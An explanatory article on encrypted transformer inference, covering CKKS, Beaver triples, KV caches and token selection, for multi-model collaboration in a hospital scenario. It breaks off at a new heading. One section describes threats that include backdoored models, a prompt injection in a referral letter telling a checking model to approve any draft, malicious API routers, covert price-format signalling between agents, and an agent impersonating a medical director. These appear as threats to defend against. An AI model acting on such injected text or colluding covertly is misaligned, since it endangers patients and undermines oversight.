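# Transformer encryption schemes for collaboration between language models without plaintext exposure

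## What the proposal asks for and who could see the data

Transformer encryption schemes for collaboration between language models would let several models work on the same text while the companies running them hold it only in encrypted form. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models (LLMs). Researchers have run single transformers on encrypted text and built systems that protect some of what passes between several models. No known system protects everything when the models belong to different owners and one owner may cheat.

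### One question, three companies

In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor asks an AI service whether a patient with failing kidneys can safely take a certain antibiotic, and attaches part of the patient's record. A routing model chooses a medical model suited to the question, and the medical model drafts an answer. A checking model compares the draft with the record and either approves it or sends it back. A different company runs each model. Researchers have built similar systems. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a pool of models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA, that jointly wrote care plans for elderly people and covered more topics than any single model did.

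All three companies can read the patient's data in plaintext, its original readable form. Encrypting the network link does not change this, because link encryption (usually TLS, the protocol that secures web pages) protects text only between the two ends of a connection. Someone tapping the cable gets ciphertext, scrambled data that is useless without the key. But the router's software decrypts the question on arrival, then opens a second encrypted connection to the medical company, whose servers decrypt it again. The checking company receives the question, the record and the draft, which is more than either of the others receives.

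Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe the same structure in API routers, gateways that forward a customer's requests to one of several model providers. The router holds the full exchange in plaintext, and the customer cannot tell the provider's genuine response from a substitute. One popular template for building such routers has 1.25 million downloads, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). These gateways only pass requests to provider accounts. Other routers also pick the model, which gives their operators a further reason to process the text. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one interface, analyses each prompt before its automatic router selects a model.

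Companies limit the exposure mainly through promises about storage. OpenRouter keeps prompts only in certain cases, such as when the customer opts in, but it screens requests in transit for child abuse material and samples a small number to sort them by topic. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company keeps nothing after processing a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required 30 days' retention from businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A hospital may care a great deal about that difference, but in either case the text is readable on the provider's machines during processing.

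Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of its cloud AI service, explains that ordinary end-to-end encryption is ruled out because data-centre hardware running a large model "requires unencrypted access to the user's request". Apple therefore decrypts requests inside specially protected servers. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company kept to protected hardware when it extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026. Encrypted computation is an attempt to avoid the unencrypted access that ordinary computation requires.

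### The August 2025 proposal

The call for encrypted collaboration comes from *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in groups of models that run partly on vehicles, medical equipment and other devices close to the user. Zero trust is a security approach that always verifies components, even those already inside the system. In the survey's healthcare example, small models on wearable and bedside devices summarise a patient's vital signs and send selected summaries to expert models in the cloud. The dangers it lists include eavesdropping between models, dishonest voting by models on a joint decision, and leaks of private data when one model requests context from another.

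The open problems at the end of the survey include "transformer-oriented encryption schemes" that would let several models work together "without any plaintext data exposure", so that "even compromised LLMs cannot access sensitive information". A related item is secure multi-party computation (MPC) combined with zero-knowledge proofs. In MPC, several parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only the agreed output. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

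Liu and colleagues propose a research direction without naming an algorithm, specifying who would hold which key, or defining "compromised". To support its feasibility, they cite a result on encryption-friendly models and credit it to Cao, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, a study of threat assessment in satellite and air networks. However, the result matches the abstract of Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*. That work involves one client, one server and one small model, so it supports the proposal's use of encryption more than its plan for collaboration between models. Liu and colleagues expect that extending the approach to several models will require new communication protocols and new ways of verifying joint decisions.

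It is also an open question how strictly to interpret "without any plaintext data exposure". *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding standard from encrypted messaging, under which outsiders must learn nothing about a message's content, including its first letter or whether it contains a given word. Formally, an attacker who has realistic computing power and knows only the message's length cannot guess any fact about the content noticeably better than chance. For a language model, this standard covers not only the prompt but also everything else derived from the patient's record, including draft answers, internal vectors and even a yes-or-no verdict from the checking model.

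Even strong encryption leaves some information unprotected. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on multiple graphics processors, does not protect the input's size, the number of generated tokens or the identity of the model. If the router sends a question to a model that handles only cancer cases, an observer can learn something about the patient from the choice of model.

### What a transformer computes

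A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector between two layers is its hidden state.

Each layer has two main parts. The attention part combines information from different tokens. It multiplies the hidden states by matrices of learned numbers (the model's weights) to produce three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and n for the length of each vector, the calculation is:

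Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √n) V

The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Each token then receives the weighted average of the value vectors, so the hidden state for "antibiotic" can take in information from "kidneys". The second part, the feed-forward layer, handles each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix.

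To write an answer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, and selects one token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the KV cache, which is patient data when it is computed from the patient's record.

Matrix multiplication uses only additions and multiplications, which the main encryption methods for transformers handle directly. Softmax also needs exponentials and a division, and practical implementations subtract the largest score first, which requires comparisons. The encryption methods must approximate or rework the exponentials, division and comparisons.

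### Computing on data without reading it

An encryption key is information used to turn plaintext into ciphertext or back. In the simplest arrangement, only the hospital holds the secret key for decryption. With ordinary encryption, a company must decrypt the data before computing on it, so it must hold a key.

Homomorphic encryption removes that need. The hospital encrypts its numbers and sends the ciphertexts to the company, which adds and multiplies them without a secret key. The hospital then decrypts the result and gets what the same operations would have given on the original numbers. If the company holds encryptions of 3 and 5, it can produce an encryption of 8 or of 15 without learning any of the four values. CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted transformers use, works on long vectors of real numbers at once and gives approximate results. The company can perform only a limited number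 of successive multiplications on a ciphertext before it must refresh it through a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping.

Secret sharing protects the data by splitting it. To share the number 37 between two servers, the hospital gives one server a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and gives the other 55. The two shares add up to 137, and dropping the hundreds leaves 37. Either share alone is a random number. The servers can add two shared values without communicating, since each adds the shares it holds. To multiply two shared values, they normally have to exchange messages masked with random numbers. MPC protocols build longer calculations from these steps, and a transformer needs a great many of them.

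Security guarantees of this kind depend on assumptions about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it receives. Rho and colleagues assume a server of this type, as does *Cerium*. A malicious party may also send false values, skip steps or substitute another calculation. A protocol that perfectly hides the patient's record from a semi-honest company can still leave the hospital with no way to notice a wrong answer.

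Parties may also collude by pooling what they hold. If both servers in the example combine their shares, they recover 37, so the protection depends on the two operators keeping their shares separate. In *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) also use "collusion" to describe agents coordinating through hidden signals. In their example, one firm's purchasing agent writes a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45 to signal another firm's inventory agent to overstate its needs. Secret sharing does not prevent this, because the signal is inside a message that the system permits.

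### Four requirements

Ko and colleagues also describe a case similar to the hospital's. A patient uploads encrypted CT and X-ray images, and models from different vendors interpret the images, make a diagnosis and write a prescription without access to the plaintext. Only the patient can decrypt the result. The patient could then change the dose and present the altered prescription to a pharmacy as the service's own. The pharmacy would have no proof of whether the prescription was genuine, because the vendors cannot sign a text they never saw.

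Taken together, the survey's wording and these cases give four requirements:

1. **Input secrecy.** None of the three companies learns anything about the question or the record, apart from metadata the hospital has agreed to reveal.
2. **Secrecy of what models pass to each other.** Drafts, verdicts, hidden states and caches get the same protection on the way from one model to the next, including from the company that receives them.
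3. **Weight secrecy.** Each company keeps its model's weights from the hospital and from the other two companies.
4. **Correctness under misbehaviour.** If a participant cheats, the hospital either still gets the right result or can tell that something went wrong.

The survey states the first two requirements explicitly. Correctness follows from its requirements that joint decisions be verifiable and that no component be trusted. Weight secrecy follows from the commercial setting, since rival companies would be unlikely to share their models with each other.

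A system can meet one requirement well and ignore another. *Cerium* cryptographically protects the query and every value derived from it, but leaves malicious servers that return wrong results out of scope. The model's weights stay in plaintext on the server, which is harmless while the owner runs it. However, neither *Cerium* nor the work of Rho and colleagues addresses customers who reconstruct a model from its outputs. Keeping messages secret is also harder when agents collaborate. Ko and colleagues point out that agents would have to manage several keys across organisations and that overheads grow steeply with the size of the network, but they give no measurements of their own.

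### Four ways a model can be compromised

The company hosting a model, one of its employees or an intruder may copy the text while the model works as intended. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour in 28 paid and 400 free API routers. Seventeen of the 428 touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency using a planted private key. The results show that some operators exploit their position, but most of the sample were free services from public communities, so the rate is weak evidence about a hospital's contracted suppliers.

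Someone may have tampered with the weights without the host's knowledge. Ko and colleagues note that attackers have uploaded models with hidden backdoors to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A medical model with such a backdoor could answer normally until a certain phrase appears in a record, then recommend a particular manufacturer's drug.

An attacker can also steer a model they haven't tampered with by putting instructions in its input, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a referral letter might contain a hidden line telling the checking model to approve any draft. The zero-trust survey describes an attack in which a malicious prompt spreads from one model to the next through their normal messages. The survey's remedies include checking inputs and monitoring the messages between models, both of which usually require readable text.

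Finally, the server may not follow the protocol. The medical company could save money by running a smaller model than the hospital paid for, or change the answer before returning it. Nine of the routers that Liu and colleagues tested injected malicious code into responses, and two activated their attacks only under chosen conditions, so a short test would probably miss them.

The categories can overlap in one incident. Ko and colleagues imagine a drug company's agent that advises a hospital's diagnostic agent while trying to sell its owner's products. It poses as a senior medical director and sends invented clinical guidelines, which lead the hospital's agent to favour expensive drugs over equally effective generic ones. The drug company's side has broken the protocol by faking an identity. The hospital's model has been compromised through its input, although its weights are unchanged and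 its host is honest.

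## Running a transformer on homomorphically encrypted text

Suppose the hospital uses only the medical company's model and encrypts its question under CKKS. The company keeps the model's weights in plaintext and computes each layer on ciphertexts. Researchers have run models of up to eight billion parameters this way, assuming a semi-honest company. The computation is slow because an ordinary transformer requires many slow operations: multiplying two ciphertexts, moving numbers around inside a ciphertext, and bootstrapping.

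### Keys and encryption

The hospital generates the keys and keeps the secret one. It gives the company a relinearisation key, which the company needs for multiplying ciphertexts, and a set of rotation keys for shifting numbers within them. These keys do not allow decryption. (Joint keys become relevant only when several companies take part.)

The hospital's own computer splits the text into tokens and looks up their embeddings before encrypting anything. Existing systems generally assume this arrangement, according to *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026). The hospital needs a copy of the embedding table to do this, so the company cannot keep that part of its weights secret.

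CKKS first converts a list of numbers into a polynomial m with whole-number coefficients, which it reduces modulo a very large number Q. In the simplest form of encryption, the hospital draws a random polynomial a and a small random error e, and uses its secret polynomial s to form a pair:

(c₀, c₁) = (m + e − a·s, a)

Whoever knows s can compute c₀ + c₁·s, which equals m + e. The error e stays in the result, which is one reason CKKS is only approximate.

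In a toy version that uses single numbers modulo 1,000, suppose the secret key is 7 and the hospital stores the number 3 as 300. With a random value of 412 and an error of 1, the first part of the ciphertext is 300 + 1 − 412 × 7 = −2,583, or 417 modulo 1,000. The company sees only 417 and 412. The hospital computes 417 + 412 × 7 = 3,301, drops the thousands and gets 301, which it reads as 3.01.

An attacker could break the toy scheme by trying every key. The real scheme relies on the ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE) assumption that, without s, no feasible computation can distinguish pairs of the form (a, a·s + e) from pairs of random polynomials. Without the error e, an attacker could solve for s with ordinary algebra. *Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), an Internet-Draft, notes that Ring-LWE is a different problem from the older learning with errors, which uses vectors and matrices. Evidence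 that one problem is hard does not automatically apply to the other.

No one has proved that Ring-LWE is hard to solve, so designers choose key sizes to withstand the best known attacks. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating encrypted text, uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a 1,763-bit modulus. By the field's published standard, this gives 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack would take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

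### Arithmetic on slots

A ciphertext of that size has 32,768 slots, each holding one number. A prompt of 128 tokens with 768 numbers per token fills exactly three ciphertexts. Every operation acts on all the slots at once, and the costs differ widely. Yu and colleagues measured the following times on a single GPU, for ciphertexts at the highest level their settings allow:

| Operation | Effect | Time (milliseconds) |
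|---|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts | Adds them slot by slot | 0.04 |
| Multiply by a plaintext | Multiplies each slot by a known number | 0.18 |
| Multiply two ciphertexts | Multiplies them slot by slot | 0.82 |
| Rotate | Shifts every number by a chosen number of slots | 0.61 |
| Bootstrap | Restores the capacity for multiplication | 126 |

Rotation is the only way to combine numbers in different slots. For example, attention scores a pair of tokens using the dot product of a query and a key, here (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 0, 3). For simplicity, this example assumes that each ciphertext has only four slots.

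1. Multiply slot by slot: (2, 2, 0, 12).
2. Rotate the result left by two, giving (0, 12, 2, 2), and add it to the unrotated version: (2, 14, 2, 14).
3. Rotate this left by one, giving (14, 2, 14, 2), and add again: (16, 16, 16, 16).

Every slot now holds the dot product, 16. The method takes two rotations for four numbers and only ten for 1,024, because each rotation doubles the number of terms in the sum.

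In a real ciphertext, other vectors occupy the neighbouring slots, and the rotations mix their values into the sums. As a result, only the first slot of each group of four holds a correct sum. The company can set the other slots to zero with one more multiplication, by a plaintext vector of ones and zeros called a mask.

### Known weights and encrypted scores

The company knows its own weights, so it can multiply the encrypted hidden states by plaintext matrices. This scales both parts of a ciphertext and leaves its form unchanged. Attention is harder because the queries, keys and values all come from the patient's record, so both sides of the multiplication are ciphertexts. The product of two ciphertexts is:

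(c₀ + c₁·s)(d₀ + d₁·s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)·s + c₁d₁·s²

Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a ciphertext with three parts instead of two, and decrypting it involves the square of the secret key. The company running the model uses the relinearisation key to turn it back into an ordinary two-part ciphertext. This step is a form of key switching, which rotations also need, and it accounts for much of the extra computing time. In a test by Rho and colleagues, multiplying an encrypted 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix took 0.275 seconds when the second matrix was plaintext and 1.259 seconds when it was encrypted.

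Multiplications also use up a ciphertext's levels, which limit how many multiplications can be done in succession. In the toy example, CKKS would store 3 as 300 and 2 as 200. Their product is 60,000, which includes the scaling factor of 100 twice. CKKS divides by 100 to return to the normal scale, and the modulus shrinks by the same factor. *Cachemir*'s settings provide 13 levels of about 41 bits each. The number of levels a computation uses depends on the length of its longest chain of multiplications, or multiplicative depth. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times uses three levels, whereas a thousand multiplications done in parallel use one.

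### Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation

Additions and multiplications can produce only polynomials, and several steps in a transformer are not polynomials. Softmax is the most troublesome of them.

A common approximation of the exponential in softmax is eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ). The company divides x by 2ᵏ, adds 1 and squares the result k times. With k = 7 and x = −2, this gives 0.133, against a true value of 0.135. The seven squarings use seven levels. Newton's method can compute the division in softmax. It starts with a guess y for 1/a and repeatedly replaces it with y(2 − ay). If a is 4, a first guess of 0.2 becomes 0.24 and then 0.2496. Each round uses two levels, and the method fails if the first guess is too far off.

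Finding the largest score requires comparisons. The result of a comparison jumps abruptly from "smaller" to "larger", and a smooth polynomial needs a high degree to approximate a jump. *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the comparisons by estimating the maximum statistically. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) does the same and also postpones some of the divisions in normalisation, which together cut bootstrapping by up to 46%.

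GELU, a function that many feed-forward layers use, multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It is smooth, so a polynomial can approximate it closely over a chosen interval. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. The mean and variance need only sums and squares, but the division needs an inverse square root. For inputs between 0.0005 and 1, Rho and colleagues compute it with a polynomial of degree 127, which uses at least seven levels, followed by three rounds of Newton's method.

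All of these approximations work only within a chosen range, outside which a polynomial can quickly produce enormous values. Rho and colleagues therefore added a penalty during the last 100 steps of pre-training whenever an input left its range. *Cachemir* uses the existing Llama-3-8B model without retraining, so it measured the inputs beforehand and found values as high as 67.5 going into one softmax. On *Cachemir*'s precision scale, where a negative score means typical errors exceed one, its softmax scored 15 and the softmax from an earlier system, MOAI, scored −17. With the approximations, the model identified paraphrases with 71.57% accuracy, compared with 71.32% for the original model.

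That result suggests that careful approximation need not harm a model, as long as new text produces values within the measured ranges. If an unusual patient record pushed a value out of range, the company could not tell, because the value is encrypted.

### When the levels run out

When a ciphertext has no levels left, the company must bootstrap it. The company first reinterprets the ciphertext under the full-sized modulus, which restores room for multiplication but adds unknown multiples of the old, smaller modulus to the hidden message. It then removes these multiples by evaluating an approximate remainder function on the ciphertext. Evaluating it takes a long encrypted calculation, so bootstrapping takes over a hundred times as long as an ordinary multiplication.

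The settings that Rho and colleagues chose allow nine successive multiplications between bootstraps. Their approximation of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, chains together polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27. This takes at least 13 successive multiplications, so the company has to bootstrap partway through the function. In one layer of their model with standard softmax, softmax took 43% of the time, bootstrapping 28%, and the main matrix multiplications only 15%.

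### Changing the model to suit the encryption

Rho and colleagues redesigned two parts of the transformer to avoid this extra computation. Their setting includes fine-tuning, in which the company continues training its model on a customer's encrypted data. A hospital could use this to adapt a model to its own records, and the resulting changes to the weights would be encrypted under the hospital's key.

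In full fine-tuning, every weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW is encrypted. The company then has to multiply encrypted hidden states by large encrypted matrices in every layer. LoRA, a widely used method of fine-tuning, limits the change to the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B

Here X holds the hidden states. W stays in plaintext, so the large multiplication XW still takes little compute. For a 768 × 768 matrix and thin matrices of width 2, the company trains 3,072 encrypted numbers instead of 589,824. Across the whole model, the number of ciphertexts holding trainable weights fell from 368 to 15.

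The other change replaces softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which scores two tokens by the distance between their query and key:

S(Q, K)ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖Qᵢ − Kⱼ‖² / (2√n))

The kernel's exponent is never positive, so the exponential never exceeds 1 and there is no need to find the largest score. The kernel also doesn't make the scores in a row add up to 1, so it needs no division. Rho and colleagues approximate the remaining exponential by squaring 14 times. In a separate test on 12 matrices of 128 × 128 scores, the kernel took 1.44 seconds and softmax took 8.99.

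They tested the design on a small model in the style of BERT, a transformer that classifies text and does not generate it. The model had two layers, 12 attention heads and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the inputs were 128 tokens long. These are the times on one GPU:

| Version, all under encryption | One fine-tuning step | One inference |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with softmax | 423.55 s | 61.84 s |
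| LoRA with softmax | 76.97 s | 42.44 s |
| LoRA with Gaussian kernel | 61.03 s | 26.50 s |

The reported speedups of 6.94 times for fine-tuning and 2.3 times for inference compare the bottom row with the top row, so the baseline is an encrypted version of the same small model, which is far slower than an unencrypted one. LoRA alone accounts for most of the fine-tuning speedup, while the kernel contributes more than LoRA to the inference speedup. Even with both changes and eight GPUs, one pass through the largest training set took 202 hours.

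The accuracy tests covered six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: judging grammar, detecting paraphrases, rating similarity, classifying sentiment, judging whether one text supports another, and judging whether one text answers another. The average score fell from 0.707 for the unencrypted baseline to 0.662 for the encrypted model. The kernel does not seem to have caused the drop, since full fine-tuning with the kernel scored 0.710 in plaintext. Adding LoRA lowered this to 0.677, and training under encryption accounts for the remaining drop to 0.662.

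Rho and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is more accurate for some tasks than others. The paraphrase detection score fell only from 0.830 to 0.815, but the grammar score fell from 0.269 to 0.158. The comparison somewhat favours the plaintext models, because their scores are the best of ten runs.

*ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further in fitting the model to the encryption. It uses BitNet, a type of model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so multiplying by them only requires adding and subtracting ciphertexts. It also replaces softmax with a sigmoid function, which handles each score separately, and reports that this requires no retraining. A company that wants to keep its existing model cannot use the BitNet part of the design.

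### Packing a matrix into a ciphertext

Designers can also save time without touching the model, by choosing carefully which number goes into which slot. *Tricycle* builds on a layout called bicyclic encoding, which reads a matrix along its diagonal. The reader moves one row down and one column right at each step, and returns to the opposite side on reaching an edge. For example, take this multiplication of a matrix by a vector:

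- first row (1, 2, 3) times (1, 0, 2) equals 7
- second row (4, 5, 6) times (1, 0, 2) equals 16

Reading the matrix diagonally gives (1, 5, 3, 4, 2, 6). The vector, repeated to the same length, is (1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 2). Multiplying slot by slot gives (1, 0, 6, 4, 0, 12). The first, third and fifth slots now hold the three terms of the first entry of the product, and the other slots hold those of the second. Adding copies of the result rotated by two and four slots gives (7, 16, 7, 16, 7, 16).

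The calculation uses one level, the minimum for any multiplication, and needs no mask. The same layout works when the second factor is a matrix, although the company then has to multiply and add several rotated pairs. The diagonal path visits every entry only if the numbers of rows and columns share no common factor, so some matrices need padding with zeros.

A transformer's attention consists of several heads, which perform the same calculation side by side with different weights. *Tricycle* extends the encoding to a three-dimensional block of numbers, so the company can multiply the matrices of several heads in one operation. It also combines a number of other savings:

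- **Fewer rotations.** To produce all shifts from 0 to 63, the company can combine seven small shifts with seven large ones, which takes 14 rotations instead of 63.
- **Later relinearisation.** The company can add up many three-part products first and convert only the sum back to two parts.
- **Complex numbers.** CKKS slots can hold complex numbers, so one slot has room for two real values.

Lim and colleagues ran BERT-Base on 128 tokens in 100.5 seconds on one GPU, six times as fast as an earlier system called Thor. *TurboFHE* (2026) has since cut the time to 8.1 seconds with eight newer GPUs. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that packing matters. They built Themis, an open-source system for running Llama 3 8B on encrypted text. Its packing layout, designed for that model, ran 4.5 times as fast as Thor's on the same hardware with the same encryption settings.

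### An encrypted KV cache

When a model generates an answer, the KV cache lets each run after the first process only the newest token's vector. For Llama-3-8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, which would leave seven-eighths of a ciphertext's slots empty. The cache also grows with every token, but earlier packing methods assumed matrices of fixed size.

*Cachemir* fills the empty slots with shifted copies of the vector. For example, with eight slots and a vector of four numbers, the starting layout is (a₀, 0, a₁, 0, a₂, 0, a₃, 0). Rotating it left by one and adding the result to the original gives (a₀, a₁, a₁, a₂, a₂, a₃, a₃, a₀). The company can then multiply by two diagonals of the weight matrix at once. It rotates the ciphertext by four, multiplies by the other two diagonals and adds the two products. A last rotation and addition puts the final results in every other slot, with unneeded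 values in between.

Clearing the leftovers would normally use up a level, but *Cachemir* folds the mask into a multiplication that the next step already performs. For the matrices that produce queries, keys and values in Llama-3-8B, the method needs 52 rotations, compared with 375 for an adapted version of an earlier method.

The cached keys use a matching layout. In the small example, one ciphertext holds the keys of two tokens, with their numbers alternating:

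(k₀₀, k₁₀, k₀₁, k₁₁, k₀₂, k₁₂, k₀₃, k₁₃)

The first digit is the token and the second is the position in its key. Attention then proceeds as follows:

1. The company spreads the new query to match: (q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁, q₂, q₂, q₃, q₃).
2. It multiplies the two ciphertexts, then rotates and adds as in the dot product above. The first two slots now hold the scores for the two tokens.
3. It masks out the repeated copies and collects the scores from all the key ciphertexts into a single one, so that it has to run softmax only once.
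4. It multiplies the softmax weights by the cached values. Each token's values are spread over several ciphertexts, so the weighted average comes out in the alternating layout that the next layer expects.

The company adds each new token's key to the cache. If the last ciphertext has room, the company changes the final rotation of the earlier multiplication so that the key's numbers land in the free slots, then adds the result to that ciphertext. Otherwise, it puts the key in a new ciphertext. Neither case requires rearranging the older keys.

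*Cachemir* also plans when to bootstrap and how many levels to restore. Operations run faster on ciphertexts with fewer levels, and bootstrapping to a lower level is also faster. The planner builds a graph of the possible levels at each step and finds the fastest path through it. It optimises one layer and reuses the plan for the rest, since the layers have the same structure. The resulting plan bootstraps a ciphertext only when it has no levels left, and often restores only some of them.

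Yu and colleagues tested the three ideas one after another on a CPU. One layer took 823 seconds with a cache alone, 523 with the new packing and 478 with the planned bootstrapping, and bootstrapping still accounted for 360 of those 478 seconds. On a GPU, the whole system needs just under 100 seconds per token. The reported speedups of 49 times over MOAI and 67 times over Thor are less certain, because the researchers calculated the older systems' times from operation counts instead of running them, and neither system used a cache. Memory use is also high. The encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens takes up about 17 gigabytes, and the encoded weights take up hundreds.

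### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the company holds an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. It cannot see which score is highest. The simplest solution is to send the scores to the hospital, which decrypts them, chooses a token, encrypts its embedding and sends that back. The hospital must then stay online and respond once per token. It also receives all the scores, which would give a dishonest customer more information for reconstructing the model than the finished text would.

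The alternative is to choose the token under encryption. A straightforward argmax, the operation that finds the position of the largest score, compares scores in pairs like a knockout tournament. A vocabulary of 32,768 tokens needs 15 rounds, each with a costly approximate comparison. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, replace the tournament with a method called CutMax. In each round, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores and replaces every score x with:

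((x − μ) / (cσ) + 1)ᵖ

Here c is a constant and p is a fixed power. Scores above the mean grow, and most others shrink towards zero. With c = 2 and p = 5, one round turns the scores 0, 1, 2 and 5 into shares of about 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 94%. After a few rounds, the result is almost a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else.

CutMax took 3.4 seconds for a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and 4.6 seconds for one of 151,936, and it found the right token for all 100 test prompts at each size. Avitan and colleagues report that it is 24 to 35 times faster than an earlier system, Nexus. The comparison is rough because Nexus ran on different GPUs and processed 32 inputs together. Within such a batch, Nexus took 2.5 seconds per input for the smaller vocabulary, less than the 3.4 seconds CutMax took for a single input.

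Most chatbots draw each token at random according to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one. *Hyperion* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this under encryption by comparing a random number with running totals of the probabilities. The method takes 0.14 seconds for 32,000 tokens, so token selection need no longer add much to the running time.

The chosen token's number remains encrypted, so the company cannot look up its embedding and has to multiply the one-hot vector by the entire embedding table. If the vector were exact, the product would be the right embedding. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no polynomial method can make the vector exact on average for this kind of sampling. The vector also gives small weights to neighbouring tokens, which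 mixes their embeddings into the result. Neighbours in a vocabulary are usually unrelated; in Llama 2's, for example, "connection" comes right after the German word "zurück".

The errors build up because each blended embedding influences the next token. In one example, a model asked to introduce itself began with a sentence about finishing university in Moscow, then repeated "MS" hundreds of times. The proposed remedy is to reorder the vocabulary so that similar tokens are adjacent, which makes a blend less harmful. For Llama 2, this raised the average similarity between neighbouring tokens from 0.024 to 0.271, where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers tested the remedy on unencrypted data and have yet to try it in a full encrypted system.

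*Cachemir*'s time per token includes running the model's layers but not choosing the next token under encryption. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents the first system to run the entire generation loop under CKKS on a GPU server, including token selection and embedding lookup, while the client stays offline. With GPT-2 small, which has well under a billion parameters, each new token took 544 seconds and 1,072 bootstraps. The first pass over the prompt took 4,630 seconds.

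Such a loop would spare the hospital a round trip for every token, but the company would not know when to stop it. A model normally ends its answer by producing a special token, which the company cannot recognise when it is encrypted. The hospital must either fix the number of steps in advance, which may be more than the answer needs, or let the company learn how long the answer is.

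## Running a transformer on data split between servers

Secret sharing replaces most of the heavy arithmetic of homomorphic encryption with messages between servers. Suppose the hospital splits its question into two random-looking shares and sends one to the medical company and the other to the checking company. Their servers can run the medical model together, although neither can read the question. Small models take only seconds this way, but the two companies can read the question if they combine their shares.

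### Multiplying two shared numbers

Addition on shares needs no messages, but multiplication does. A product of two shared numbers has four parts:

(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁

Each server can compute one of the first two parts alone. The last two combine shares from different servers, and exchanging those shares would reveal x and y. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The servers receive shares of all three before the question arrives.

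To multiply 7 by 5 with the triple 3, 2 and 6, the servers might hold the following shares. The shares in each row add up to the true value after dropping the hundreds.

| Value | Medical company's share | Checking company's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 82 | 25 |
| y = 5 | 41 | 64 |
| a = 3 | 90 | 13 |
| b = 2 | 55 | 47 |
| c = 6 | 38 | 68 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The medical company gets 92 and 86, and the checking company gets 12 and 17.
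2. The servers exchange these results and add them. Both now know that x − a is 4 and y − b is 3.
3. Each server adds its share of c, 4 times its share of b and 3 times its share of a. The medical company also adds 4 × 3. It ends up with 38 + 220 + 270 + 12 = 540, or 40, and the checking company with 68 + 188 + 39 = 295, or 95.

The new shares, 40 and 95, add up to 135, which stands for 35. The method works because 7 × 5 = (a + 4)(b + 3) = ab + 4b + 3a + 12 = 6 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 35.

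The opened differences reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and the servers don't know them. However, each triple can be used safely only once. If the servers used the same a for a second number, they could subtract one opened difference from the other and learn the difference between the two secret numbers.

A third party called a dealer can hand out the triples. *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the servers can instead make them using homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party picks one of several messages without the sender learning which. *SecureRouter* (2026), which chooses between models on data split between servers, uses oblivious transfer to fetch the chosen model's weights.

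### A transformer layer on shares

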